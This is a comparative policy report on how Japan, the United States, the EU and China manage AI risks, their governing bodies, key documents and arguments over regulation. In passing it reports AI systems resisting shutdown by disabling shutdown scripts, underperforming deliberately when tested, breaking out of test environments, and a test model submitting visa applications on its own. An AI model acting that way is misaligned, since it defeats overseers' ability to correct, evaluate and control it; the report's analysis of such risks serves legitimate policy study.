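# National AI strategies of Japan, the United States, the European Union and China compared on risk management and international cooperation

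## The four governments and the documents being compared

A national AI strategy is an official statement of what a government wants from artificial intelligence (AI) and what it plans to do about it. Japan, the United States, China and the European Union, which makes law for 27 countries, have all issued such statements, most of them several times. All four say they want to promote AI and manage its risks, but they worry about different harms, ask different things of companies and seek different foreign partners. Their documents also range from a regulation that companies must obey to a list of recommendations that the next president could discard on taking office.

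### The terms

A strategy document is any official text in which a government states its aims for AI, whether or not it has legal force. Promotion is public action to speed the development or use of AI, such as funding, infrastructure, procurement and lighter rules. One example is GENAI, the Japanese government's in-house AI service. In *Japan's Second Artificial Intelligence Basic Plan* (2026), the Cabinet Office says 180,000 government employees are involved. Risk management is public action to find, prevent or limit harm from AI, such as the technical evaluation of models by Japan's AI Safety Institute. A single measure can be both. Under the same plan, Japanese ministries are to use the most capable AI models to search critical government systems for security holes, which spreads the use of AI and reduces a security risk.

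Misuse risk is the risk of harm from people who use an AI system for a harmful purpose, such as breaking into a hospital's computers. President Donald Trump told the US Attorney General to prioritize prosecuting AI-assisted break-ins in the June 2026 order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. Safety risk is the risk that an AI system itself fails or acts against its operators' intentions, up to the point where they lose control of it. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) describes a small case that reached the White House in October 2026, in which a test model at the American company Anthropic had submitted visa applications. The two risks need different remedies because prosecutors can deter a hacker but not a malfunctioning program. They can also be hard to tell apart. Japanese officials are concerned about AI agents,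 systems that plan and carry out tasks on their own, that could find a weakness in a network, build an attack and revise it when it fails. A criminal might have launched such an agent, or it might have strayed from a legitimate task.

A frontier model is one of the most capable general AI models of its time. Lawmakers need a more precise definition, and they have chosen different ones. The EU relies mainly on training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Above 10^25 operations (ten trillion trillion), EU law presumes that a general-purpose model carries "systemic risk", the EU's term for large-scale risks specific to the most capable models. California set its threshold ten times higher, at 10^26, in a 2025 law on frontier developers. Developers can estimate compute before training starts, which makes it a convenient trigger, but it is only a rough guide to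 what the finished model can do. The June 2026 US order gives compute no formal role. Instead, the director of the National Security Agency decides which models count as "covered frontier models", using classified tests of their capabilities in cyber operations. The same model may therefore count as "frontier" under EU law but not under California's law or the US order.

Soft law means guidelines, codes and commitments that carry no legal penalty. Japan's government adopted such guidelines on the appropriate development and use of AI on 19 December 2025. Another example is the accord that AI chief executives signed with Trump in September 2026. Trump calls it "morally binding", which fairly describes soft law in general.

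That same month, on 29 September, Trump signed an order replacing the term "artificial intelligence", as the White House announced in *President Donald J. Trump Inaugurates The Era of Super Intelligence* (2026). Federal agencies must now say "super intelligence", and the president's science adviser had 60 days to draft a legal definition, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'*. Researchers have long used "superintelligence" to mean AI far beyond human ability, but when American officials now refer to "SI companies", they mean AI companies.

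### Before 2025

The earliest national plans, published by the United States in October 2016 and Japan in March 2017, dealt with research and technology. In July 2017 China's State Council, the country's cabinet, published a more ambitious one, the New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan, which aimed to make China the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. It was mostly about industry and research, but it also called for laws and ethical norms. On 29 March 2019 Japan adopted principles for a "human-centered AI society". The principles are soft law, and the Japanese cabinet still cites them in both of its recent plans as what those plans are meant to realise.

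The European Commission instead proposed a binding regulation, the AI Act, in April 2021. The EU institutions were still negotiating it when ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, and they added rules for general-purpose models before the Act entered into force in August 2024. In the United States, the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act, which dealt mainly with coordinating research, became law on 1 January 2021. President Joe Biden took a larger step with Executive Order 14110 on safe, secure and trustworthy AI, dated 30 October 2023 in the legal database Counsel Stack. The Trump administration revoked the order less than fifteen months later, on its first day in office, according to a legal commentary on Mondaq (2026). Three days after that, Trump ordered his advisers to write a replacement strategy within 180 days.

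Of the four, only the United States and China have several companies at or near the frontier. As of December 2026, the American companies OpenAI, Anthropic and Google build the most capable public models. Chinese developers such as DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot AI are some months behind but lead in models that anyone can download. The EU has Mistral, in Paris, which trains large general models but does not match the leaders. Japan has its own developers, but none are at the frontier. In the first *Artificial Intelligence Basic Plan* (2025), the Cabinet Office conceded that Japan's investment trailed even that of some smaller economies. Half a year later it added that the gaps in usage and private investment had widened during 2025. Unlike officials in Washington and Beijing, European and Japanese officials therefore write rules largely for models that foreign companies make.

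### Who decides

Japan has the simplest arrangement, at least on paper. Its AI Act of 2025 created an AI Strategic Headquarters, chaired by the prime minister and including all cabinet ministers, according to the government's *Outline of the Act on Promotion of Research and Development* on the site Japanese Law Translation. Because the two bodies have the same members, agreement in the headquarters is close to agreement in the cabinet. The cabinet adopts the Basic Plan that Article 18 of the Act requires, and the plan lists the ministries in charge of each measure. The headquarters has a coordinating role, while ministries regulate companies under earlier criminal and sector laws. The Diet, Japan's parliament, would have to pass anything stricter. Oversight within the government is also light. Under the second plan, the headquarters is to collect information about AI incidents and then "encourage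 ministries and agencies to voluntarily inspect and review" their own arrangements.

Authority over AI in the United States is split among the White House, federal agencies, Congress and the 50 states, which are currently in open dispute over it. The White House sets the direction. Three of Trump's senior officials wrote the AI Action Plan of July 2025: Michael Kratsios, the science policy director; David Sacks, then special adviser for AI; and Marco Rubio, the secretary of state. They drew on more than 10,000 responses to a public request for ideas. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, pointed out when the plan appeared that it contained proposals, limited to tools the federal government already had. Trump turned some of the proposals into instructions the same day by signing three executive orders.

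An executive order binds federal agencies but cannot repeal a state law, so Trump's order of December 2025 against state AI laws works through other means (Federal Register, 2025). The Attorney General is to set up a task force to challenge such laws in court, and the Commerce Department is to list the "onerous" ones within 90 days. States on that list lose access to part of a federal broadband fund. The Federal Communications Commission and the Federal Trade Commission are to examine whether federal rules can displace state ones. White House advisers are to draft a bill, because only Congress can settle the matter by statute. The administration had taken a milder position five months earlier in its Action Plan, which the policy archive AGORA reproduces as *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025). There it said it should not interfere with states' right to pass "prudent" laws.

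States continue to regulate AI despite federal opposition. California and New York have passed laws on frontier models, and the Justice Department has joined a lawsuit by the AI company xAI against a Colorado law on algorithmic discrimination, according to a review by the law firm Pillsbury (2026). Congress has drafted federal standards but has not yet enacted one. A bipartisan House draft from June 2026 would override state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). A September draft from Senate negotiators would combine the override with a duty of care for AI companies and a federal power to block unsafe models, according to Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026). After the November 2026 midterm elections, Smith (2026) judged in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* that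 the patchwork of state laws would survive, though a federal standard had become possible.

The newest American body is the Super Intelligence Force, a task force led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Its other members are the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's chief technology officer and the head of the federal personnel office, and it reports to Trump and his chief of staff, according to *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton to lead new 'Super Intelligence Force'* (Fortune, 2026). At its first meeting, on 15 October 2026, the group adopted a charter that gives it until mid-February 2027 to settle how the government should handle AI. It also commissioned a report on AI risks. The members did not discuss any new laws or rules, according to a White House account relayed by Stan.

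In the EU, the European Commission, which is the executive, drafts legislation. The European Parliament, which citizens elect, and the Council, made up of ministers from the national governments, can each amend a draft and must both approve it. Once in force, a regulation applies directly in every member state. The Commission's AI Office supervises general-purpose models, and national authorities enforce most of the other rules. Member states keep responsibility for national security and hold much of the public money. A Commission plan such as the AI Continent Action Plan of April 2025 therefore depends on national governments for a good part of its funding, and on Parliament and the Council for any change in the law.

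In China, the Communist Party sets the direction through its top leadership and central commissions, and state bodies carry it out. The State Council issues plans and "opinions", which are instructions to ministries and provincial governments. The National Development and Reform Commission steers investment, and the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology oversees industry. The Cyberspace Administration of China writes and enforces many of the rules for AI services offered to the public. It is both the office of a Party commission and a state regulator that can issue binding rules. The national legislature can pass AI statutes but has not yet passed a general one.

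### The main documents

The table lists the documents that matter most for a comparison as of December 2026.

| Government | Document | Date | Legal status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | AI Act (Act No. 53 of 2025) | Passed 28 May 2025, fully in force 1 September 2025 | Statute; companies have a duty to cooperate, without penalties |
| Japan | First AI Basic Plan | 23 December 2025 | Cabinet decision under Article 18 of the AI Act |
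| Japan | Second AI Basic Plan | 14 July 2026 | Current plan under the same article |
| United States | AI Action Plan | 23 July 2025 | Presidential programme; recommendations to federal agencies |
| United States | Orders on data centre permits, AI exports and "woke AI" | 23 July 2025 | Executive orders; bind federal agencies |
| United States | Order on a national policy framework (state AI laws) | December 2025 | Executive order; binds federal agencies, not states |
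| United States | Order on advanced AI innovation and security | 2 June 2026 | Executive order; its framework for developers is voluntary |
| United States | Order on the term "super intelligence" | 29 September 2026 | Executive order; binds federal agencies |
| European Union | AI Act (Regulation 2024/1689) | In force 1 August 2024, applies in stages | Regulation; binds companies directly, with fines |
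| European Union | AI Continent Action Plan | 9 April 2025 | Commission policy paper; not binding |
| China | Global AI Governance Action Plan | 26 July 2025 | Diplomatic proposal; not binding |
| China | Opinions on the AI Plus initiative | August 2025 | State Council guidance to ministries and provinces |
| China | AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0 | 15 September 2025 | Technical guidance from a standards committee; not binding |

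Sources give different dates for Japan's AI Act. Most of the Act took effect on 4 June 2025 and the rest on 1 September, according to *Act on Promotion of Research and Development, and Utilisation of AI-related Technology* (2026), an entry in the OECD's database of AI policies.

### Comparing unlike documents

Most of the obvious pairings in this table are misleading. Japan and the EU each have an "AI Act", but the EU's consists largely of duties for companies, while Japan's mainly requires the government to make a plan, gather information and give advice. Comparing the EU's Act with the American Action Plan would wrongly suggest that American developers face no binding rules, when California and New York have written some and federal computer-crime law also applies to AI. AI Plus is a programme for spreading AI through the economy, not China's equivalent of the EU regulation. China's binding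 rules are in other documents, such as the measures on generative AI services that the Cyberspace Administration and six other bodies brought into force in August 2023.

Database labels can obscure a document's legal status. AGORA lists the Action Plan as "enacted" on 23 July 2025, the same label a statute would get, although no legislature voted on it. AGORA also records that the plan applies mainly to the government and not to the private sector, which is more useful than the label.

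A fairer method is to compare documents that do the same thing. The American Action Plan is a statement of aims, so it belongs beside the AI Continent Action Plan, AI Plus and Japan's Basic Plans. Binding duties belong beside other binding duties, whichever level of government imposed them. If a government has nothing in a category, that counts as a finding only after a search outside its headline strategy. For example, CSET noticed that the Action Plan contained nothing on immigration, even though many respondents, including Google, had stressed its importance for AI talent. The administration plainly had an immigration policy but had left this contentious subject out of the document.

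Legal form is also an imperfect guide to a document's practical effect. Chinese State Council opinions carry no fines for companies, but ministries and provinces are expected to act on them, and funding tends to follow. In the United States, the leaders of the Super Intelligence Force have warned companies that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated". No new rule backs the warning, but companies that sell to the federal government, or that may need its goodwill, still have reason to listen. Whether such pressure works as well as a legal duty has to be judged by what companies and officials did afterwards.

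The documents also differ in how easily they can be changed. Trump revoked Biden's order with a single signature. Japan's cabinet, which describes its approach as a "perpetual beta", intentionally replaced its first Basic Plan in under seven months. The EU took more than three years to turn its proposal into law, and Parliament and Council must agree again to amend it. A promise in an EU regulation is therefore harder to withdraw than one in an American order, and slower to correct if it turns out to be a mistake.

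English translations limit how closely the Japanese and Chinese texts can be read. The Japanese government marks its English versions of both Basic Plans as provisional, and they translate the title of the AI Act differently, with "utilization" of AI in the first and "deployment" in the second. The Chinese word *anquan* means both "safety" and "security", so only the risks listed in the AI Safety Governance Framework, not its title, can show whether it is concerned with accidents, attacks or threats to the state.

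## Which risks each government sets out to manage

All four governments count cyberattacks and terrorists' use of AI to make weapons among the technology's dangers, but they differ on other risks. EU law treats discrimination as a central risk, while the American Action Plan barely mentions it. Chinese regulators police chatbots' political answers, unlike Japanese officials. Only the EU and China have a separate category for models that escape their operators' control.

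### The four lists

Japan's Cabinet Office sorts AI risks into technical, social and national security risks in its second Basic Plan, and explains each group only by example. The technical example is a large-scale failure in which one malfunction triggers the next; the social examples are effects on employment and unclear responsibility for an AI agent's actions; and the national security example is a cyberattack that an AI system carries out on its own. The groups overlap, since a malfunctioning agent that attacked a power grid would be both a technical and a national security risk. This matters little in practice because the plan assigns ministries to particular measures, not to classes of risk.

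Most of the other worries in the plan concern everyday life, including unauthorised use of people's faces and voices, copyright infringement, widening inequality and a dependence on AI that leads to "shallow thinking". Officials also want Japan to avoid relying too heavily on any one country or company and to keep trade secrets from leaking abroad. Terrorism with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons appears only in part of one line, in a task for the police. The plan's examples of risks do not include loss of control, although the Cabinet Office wants developers to build "control functions" into models and wants people to stay responsible for decisions.

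The American Action Plan does not formally classify risks. Its introduction, which CNAS's *Noteworthy* (2025) annotates, sets out three principles: AI should complement American workers, AI systems should be free of "ideological bias", and the government should stop malicious actors from misusing or stealing the technology while watching for "emerging and unforeseen risks". More specific dangers appear in the part on diplomacy and security, where the official site for the White House's *AI Action Plan* lists frontier-model risks and biosecurity alongside export controls and Chinese influence in international bodies. The administration thus treats dangerous capabilities mainly as an issue of national security and rivalry between states.

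*America's AI Action Plan* states that the most powerful systems "may pose novel national security risks in the near future", a passage Bullock (2025) praises in *Ten Highlights of the White House's AI Action Plan*. The risks include cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons. The law firm Steptoe's *National Security and the AI Action Plan* remarks that AI safety researchers would recognise all of these concepts, even though the administration does not use the phrase "AI safety". It also finds that most of the safety proposals are for guidance, standards and voluntary evaluations. R Street's *Cyber and National Security Implications of America's AI Action Plan* adds that officials are to assess the threats in close coordination with the companies that build the models.

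The most distinctive risk in the American strategy is "ideological bias", meaning political slant in a model's answers. Federal agencies are to buy language models only from developers who keep them "objective and free from top-down ideological bias". The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is to delete references to misinformation, climate change and diversity, equity and inclusion from its risk management framework. CSET's *Trump's Plan for AI* points out that the framework does not specifically mention misinformation, so this instruction was partly symbolic. The words "top-down" matter more because, read literally, they limit the procurement rule to bias that developers introduce deliberately. Caleb Withers, one of the CNAS researchers, noted that a model often picks up political leanings from its training data without any decision by its developer.

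The EU sorts AI mainly by use. The AI Act is meant to protect health, safety and fundamental rights. According to *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy* (2026), Article 5 bans certain practices, Annex III lists high-risk uses, and Articles 9 to 15 set the main requirements for high-risk systems. Recruitment is one of the Annex III uses. This approach works poorly for general-purpose models, whose developers cannot know every use in advance, so the EU has a second list for them in its July 2025 code of practice.

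Experts wrote the code, and *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025) describes how its first appendix defines systemic risk. The appendix starts broadly, with risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. It then names four specific systemic risks:

- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons
- loss of control
- cyber offence
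- harmful manipulation

A sample *Safety and Security Framework* from the evaluation group METR shows how a developer might define these terms. In it, cyber offence means enabling attacks that would normally take well-resourced human experts, and loss of control covers behaviour that could get around human oversight or pursue unintended objectives.

The code's drafters argued over whether to concentrate on such extreme dangers or give other social harms equal attention, and largely settled on the extreme dangers. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* criticises this outcome because the four named risks hardly cover fundamental rights, except to a limited extent under manipulation. Annex III partly answers this criticism, since it protects job applicants whatever model the hiring tool uses. It helps less when a biased general-purpose model is built into thousands of products that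 are not on the high-risk list.

China lists the most risks. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, by Sheehan and Singer (2025) of the Carnegie Endowment, counts nearly thirty in the country's AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0 of September 2025. Two bodies under the Cyberspace Administration, the cybersecurity standards committee TC260 and the national computer emergency response centre, released the framework with contributions from universities and companies such as Alibaba and Huawei. It covers inherent risks, which arise in models, data and computing equipment; application risks, which arise in use; and derivative risks, which affect society at large. According to SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*, this version added the derivative class and a scale of five risk levels, from low to extremely serious, based on where a system works, how intelligent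 it is and how widely people use it.

The framework lists an unusually wide range of derivative risks. Passages translated by China Daily and quoted in *Framework seeks to keep AI in line* (Jiang, 2025) cover falling demand for labour, the strain of data centres on electricity, land and water, and emotional dependence on human-like products. They also describe a risk to the "traditional social order", because AI could upend conventional views on employment, childbirth and education. Another risk is that AI might one day replicate itself, develop self-awareness and end up "vying with humanity for control". The framework recommends addressing this last risk with circuit breakers and "one-click control" for extreme situations, and by leaving the final say to people at critical stages.

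TC260 replaced version 2.0 on 14 September 2026, according to Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026). TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) keeps the three groups of risks but adds separate sections on AI agents and robots. It is also more concrete about loss of control: version 2.0 speculated about self-awareness, while version 3.0 cites industry reports of models that refused to shut down and disabled the shutdown script, deliberately performed worse when they detected a test, or broke out of a test environment into real outside systems to improve their scores. The preface calls for vigilance because AI has begun to improve itself and could develop faster than people can foresee or control.

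Some entries in the new version are plainly geopolitical. TC260 lists export controls by "individual countries" with a technological monopoly as a supply-chain risk. It also criticizes closed models, which outsiders cannot easily audit, but acknowledges that users can remove the safeguards from open ones.

In an interview for CCTV News' *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), the law professor Wen Yuheng compared the non-binding framework to a ruler that regulators can hold up against a company's conduct. Sheehan and Singer concluded that the main audience for version 2.0 was domestic, though the framework's official English translation and mentions of China's diplomatic initiatives suggest that it may also be meant for foreign readers. TC260 released version 2.0 during China's cybersecurity week, even though the UN General Assembly was meeting the week after, and the first version had already led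 to Chinese technical standards.

### Four cases

The table applies the four schemes to the same four systems.

| Case | Japan | United States | European Union | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An agent that finds unknown software flaws | National security risk, and a tool for defence | National security risk | Systemic risk: cyber offence | Application risk: threat to cybersecurity |
| A hiring tool that discriminates | Social risk, by implication | Not a listed risk; older civil rights law applies | High-risk use that threatens fundamental rights | Inherent risk: biased algorithm |
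| A chatbot that gives politically unwelcome answers | Not a risk unless the answers are false or harmful | "Ideological bias", if the government is the buyer | Not a risk unless it amounts to harmful manipulation or illegal content | Content risk, under binding rules |
| A model that resists correction | Technical risk, by implication | A research problem; no separate risk class | Systemic risk: loss of control | Inherent risk (unexpected behaviour); in the extreme, a derivative risk |

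The governments disagree least about the risk from AI agents that find software flaws. TC260 analyses this risk in the most detail, distinguishing criminals who use AI to attack from agents that start an attack on their own while pursuing a legitimate task. It also warns that uneven progress in AI could upset the balance of cyber capabilities between states.

The governments disagree about what sort of problem an AI hiring tool poses. China's TC260 treats bias as a defect in the algorithm, caused by designers' preferences or poor data. EU lawmakers focus on the rejected applicant and classify the use as high-risk even before anyone has found a defect. The Trump administration has no category for it and has joined a lawsuit against Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination. The best argument for the American position is that civil rights law already prohibits employers from discriminating,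 with or without software. That argument is weaker where applicants cannot tell that software rejected them or on what grounds, because they then have little evidence to take to court. Japan's Basic Plan mentions fairness, human rights and the prevention of exclusion, but not hiring.

China differs most from the others in treating politically unwelcome chatbot answers as a risk to manage. Its 2023 rules for generative AI require services that can influence public opinion to undergo security assessments and adhere to "core socialist values", according to *Bounding the Black Box* (2026). Technical documents give the details. TC260's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024) includes guidance on how to answer questions about China's political system and history. A national standard on the same subject, SAMR and SAC's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025),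 took effect in November 2025. CSET, which translated both, doubts that the authorities can enforce the stricter parts of the standard while Chinese companies compete so fiercely and update their models so quickly.

Officials in the United States and China both judge a model's politics, but Chinese officials have broader power. A company that fails the American test for "ideological bias" loses federal contracts but can still sell the same chatbot to everyone else, while China's rules apply to services for the general public. Japan and the EU concentrate on deception instead. The Japanese government is funding technology that detects AI-generated content, and the EU code covers manipulation, whatever its political direction.

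The European and Chinese schemes can easily accommodate the risk of a model that resists correction, while the American plan approaches it through research. ARI's *Seven Key Features of Trump's AI Plan*, from an advocacy group, praises the plan's call for investment in interpretability (working out why a model produces a given output), control and robustness. Funding research could do more good than listing the risk, but it does not give companies a standard for deciding when a model is too dangerous to use. The Japanese plan has a similar gap. It directs the AI Safety Institute to develop technical controls such as guardrails, but does not describe a model that works against them.

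### Claude Mythos

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos, a model that officials in Tokyo and Beijing later treated as a cybersecurity concern. It resembled the first case in the table, and it gave governments a reason to act on risk categories that they had until then mostly just described in documents.

Japan changed its strategy in the draft of its second Basic Plan, which the government published on 19 June. According to the Jiji Press report *Japan to Enhance Global Cooperation on AI Risks*, the drafters had models such as Mythos in mind when they stressed the growing danger of AI-assisted cyberattacks. They also proposed working more closely with foreign governments and AI developers.

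The plan's main instrument against such attacks is a cybersecurity package called Project YATA-Shield. Under it, according to the Cabinet Office, the government warns operators of critical infrastructure so that they strengthen their defences. It also tests protective measures in finance and a few other fields before extending them, trains specialists, and prepares its own information systems. The package also includes the ministries' use of frontier models to search for flaws. Alongside the package, officials are to urge software vendors to find and fix weaknesses early, and the AI Safety Institute is to evaluate how capable new models are at cyber operations. The Cabinet Secretariat leads a group of twelve ministries and agencies.

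YATA-Shield treats AI as both the threat and the best defence against it. This makes sense because a defender who finds a flaw first can repair it before anyone exploits it. Japan's ministries need foreign models to search their most sensitive systems, though the same plan warns against excessive dependence on any country or company. Private operators receive warnings and support, which help only if they have the staff to act on them.

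Trump signed the order on advanced AI on 2 June, less than two months after Mythos was announced. The order's focus on cyber capabilities fits a model like Mythos, but the timing alone does not prove that Mythos prompted it. As in the Action Plan, the administration treated powerful models as a national security matter and held that the government should know what they can do.

The EU's code of practice had covered cyber offence since the previous July, so the EU did not need a new category. Under European rules, the developer acts first and must assess and reduce the risk of a model it offers on the EU market. The EU therefore already had a procedure in place in April, while Japan and the United States did not. This procedure does not give European banks or hospitals access to a model they could use to search their own software for vulnerabilities.

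Chinese officials were wary of closed American models, including Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber, on national security grounds, according to a short summary in ChinaTechNews' *China's Strategic Response to AI Escaping Human Control* (2026). The summary also mentions a call by the state security minister, Chen Yixin, for stronger AI security. Chinese developers promote models with downloadable weights partly because security teams can inspect, modify and use them for defence, according to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026). Attackers can download these models too, which is why version 3.0 of the framework mentions the removal of safeguards. Its section on cyberattacks, published five months after the announcement, is the clearest official Chinese statement of the problem, although TC260 does not present it as a response to Mythos.

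All four governments could classify the AI model Mythos as a cybersecurity risk, but they differed about who should have such a model. Japanese officials wanted to use it, American officials wanted to test it, EU law made its developer responsible for it, and Chinese officials distrusted a tool that only American companies controlled.

### The *Qiushi* essay and loss of control

In November 2026 *Qiushi*, the Chinese Communist Party's theory journal, published an essay called *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* It warns that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and raises the possibility that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan of Carnegie called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative outlet, according to *Trump on superintelligence*,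 a LessWrong forum post from that month.

Sheehan's judgement is about the journal's standing. Chinese academics have discussed such risks for years, but an essay in *Qiushi* shows that the Party is willing to have them raised under its own name. The essay also fits a trend in official documents. Sheehan and Singer report that the Beijing professor Hong Yanqing regarded the treatment of extreme risks as one of the most important changes in version 2.0 of the framework. Version 3.0, which appeared two months before the essay, went further. The concern has also spread to industry. Thorbecke (2026), in *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?*, describes a debate in China over agents that escaped their test environments and broke into other systems.

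Strict rules seem unlikely to follow soon. The essay is not binding. Control of politically sensitive content had driven China's binding AI rules up to late 2025, when Sheehan and Singer judged that Beijing gave development more weight than risk "in both rhetoric and practice". *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*, published by the newsletter Geopolitechs in 2025, observed that academics were still debating AI governance intensely, while the Cyberspace Administration had grown cautious about new binding law and relied on annual updates to the framework. The framework still describes innovation as the first priority.

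Not all Chinese experts rank the danger as high as the *Qiushi* essay does. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026), also published in November by a group led by researchers in Beijing and Cambridge, treats crime and misuse, false information, and failures of critical systems as the most pressing risks because they are already causing harm. It says catastrophic risks "remain insufficiently understood", but still recommends testing for dangerous capabilities before deployment wherever the damage might be widespread and hard to reverse. Such testing is a practical response to the *Qiushi* warning even for people who doubt it. The essay is therefore strong evidence that the Party takes loss of control seriously as an idea, but weak evidence of what its regulators will require.

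### Shared words and different aims

These documents sometimes use the same word for different risks, which can make the governments seem to agree more than they do. "Bias" is the clearest example. EU law mostly uses it to mean unfair treatment of people, such as a hiring tool marking down women, while the American plan, which also removes diversity, equity and inclusion from federal guidance, uses it to mean a model's political slant. An American company that corrects its model for unequal treatment of groups to satisfy European customers could therefore have to persuade a federal buyer that the correction was not ideological.

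The meaning of "trustworthy" varies just as much. The American plan uses the word for systems that pursue objective truth. Japan's Cabinet Office links trustworthy AI to Japanese culture and customs, and to the country's freedom to choose its suppliers. TC260's principles for trustworthy AI begin with human control. "Security" is ambiguous in the same way as the Chinese word *anquan*, which Sheehan and Singer say can cover anything from a model's cybersecurity to the policing of political topics.

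Even "loss of control" is an imprecise term. Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025) found no Chinese definition of it in the context of AI. Working from the general meaning, the paper distinguishes a system that stops following rules or human wishes from people losing the ability to manage it. Neither meaning specifies which people should be in control. Sheehan and Singer observe that for the Party, AI that escapes human control also escapes the Party's control.

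Governments with different motives can still want the same safety tests. An evaluator can run the same experiment in Beijing, Brussels or Washington to see whether a model will disable its own shutdown script, and every government would want a model that passes. The same is true of tests for whether a model could help a terrorist make a pathogen. The World Internet Conference report supports this view. Its contributors, who included experts from Alibaba, Huawei, the British Standards Institution and the French group SaferAI, agreed on definitions of catastrophic risk and red teaming, although they took part as individuals and left out military uses.

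No government wants technical failures, but the United States and China disagree about political content. NIST's testing centre is to examine Chinese models for agreement with Communist Party talking points, while Chinese rules require public chatbots to respect the Party's values. A model that did well by one standard would tend to do badly by the other. A shared definition of "bias" would not help, because each government regards the answers the other wants as faults.

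## The reasons given for promoting AI and for restraining it

How far a government should go to avoid the risks of AI depends partly on the money, time and influence it could lose by taking precautions. The Trump administration argues that heavy regulation would make the United States lose a race with China. European and Japanese officials argue that managing risks makes people more willing to use AI. Japan's government adds that rules should be mostly voluntary and easy to revise. China's government says that development and security must advance together under state direction.

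### The American race argument

The bluntest official version is the Trump administration's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the December order against state AI laws. In it, Trump wrote that American companies "must be free to innovate without cumbersome regulation" if they are to win. Combined with the introduction to the Action Plan, his argument amounts to four claims:

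- The United States is racing China for leadership in AI.
- The country with the largest AI ecosystem, from chips to applications, will set global standards and reap the economic and military benefits.
- Regulation slows companies down, especially start-ups facing 50 different sets of state rules.
- Staying ahead adds more to national security than lighter oversight takes away.

Officials seldom state the last claim outright, but the conclusion depends on it.

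*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that China is not obviously trying, at least in public, to be first to superintelligence as the paper defines it. It warns that China may feel compelled to try if the idea of a race takes hold. Prominent Chinese figures do see some kind of contest. In the Communist Party's newspaper, the computer scientist Gao Wen called AI a "strategic commanding height" of great-power competition (quoted in Abiri, 2025, *Mutually Assured Deregulation*). The United States and China can compete for customers and military advantage without either aiming at superintelligence. But that kind of contest has no finish line, unlike the space race to which the Action Plan compares it, so it is hard to say when the United States would have won and could accept stricter rules.

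The claim about standards is only partly true. The EU has no leading developer of its own, but it sets legal terms for American developers because they want to sell to Europeans. The claim holds better for technical habits, since programmers tend to build on whatever models they already use. The Americans had reason to worry about this, as Caleb Withers wrote in CNAS's July 2025 commentary on the plan that Chinese downloadable models were beating American ones in both capability and use. His colleague Vivek Chilukuri saw a tension between calling for "dominance" and asking allies to rely on American technology, when some of them already fear depending on it.

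Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, doubts that any lead in AI would last. On Chatbot Arena, a website where users vote for the better of two anonymous answers, the best American model's advantage over the best Chinese one fell from 9.3% in January 2024 to 1.7% in February 2025. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, the gap shrank from 17.5 percentage points to 0.3 during 2024. Yet the United States had about ten times as much AI computing infrastructure as China. Abiri attributes the convergence to cheaper training, openly published models and researchers who change employers.

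These figures probably overstate the convergence, because scores bunch together once a test becomes easy. Chinese developers were still some months behind in December 2026. The evidence counts against lasting dominance, but a lead of a few months can still be valuable, for example to defenders who get a model like Claude Mythos before attackers do. Abiri accepts that a short lead could justify some sacrifice if it brought decisive benefits.

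AI companies argue that rules would slow them down because compliance takes money away from research, approval takes time, and founders and investors may move elsewhere. Abiri answers with examples of regulation that helped. Companies that completed testing in the British financial regulator's "sandbox", a supervised trial scheme, attracted 6.6 times as much investment as their peers. But promising companies are more likely to enter and complete such a scheme, so the scheme itself may not explain the whole difference. Abiri also reports that 57% of institutional investors see clear regulation as the main catalyst for growth, and presents this as a finding about AI, but it concerns digital assets. Abiri concedes that bad rules do harm. The Dodd-Frank Act, which tightened American banking law after the 2008 financial crisis, raised the industry's costs by more than $50 billion a year, and 90%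 of small banks reported higher compliance costs.

China's own AI rules complicate the American argument against regulation. In January 2025 David Sacks complained that Biden's order had "hamstrung" American companies without asking whether China would do the same to its own, and added "Obviously not." But China had required security assessments for public chatbots since 2023. Baidu, one of its largest technology companies, had to hold back its ERNIE Bot for roughly six months while regulators completed one. Such rules may have slowed Chinese companies, but they did not stop them from catching up.

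Abiri's most serious objection is that lighter oversight could make the United States less safe, by letting companies release models that help terrorists make biological weapons or that nobody can control. The best reply is that the US government can inspect and influence American models but has little influence over Chinese ones. That reply works only if the government uses its influence, which it began to do in 2026 with the June order on powerful models and the voluntary September accord with AI companies. ChinaTechNews' *Chinese Policy Analyst Attacks America's New 'Super Intelligence'* (2026) names OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Google and Nvidia among the accord's signatories.

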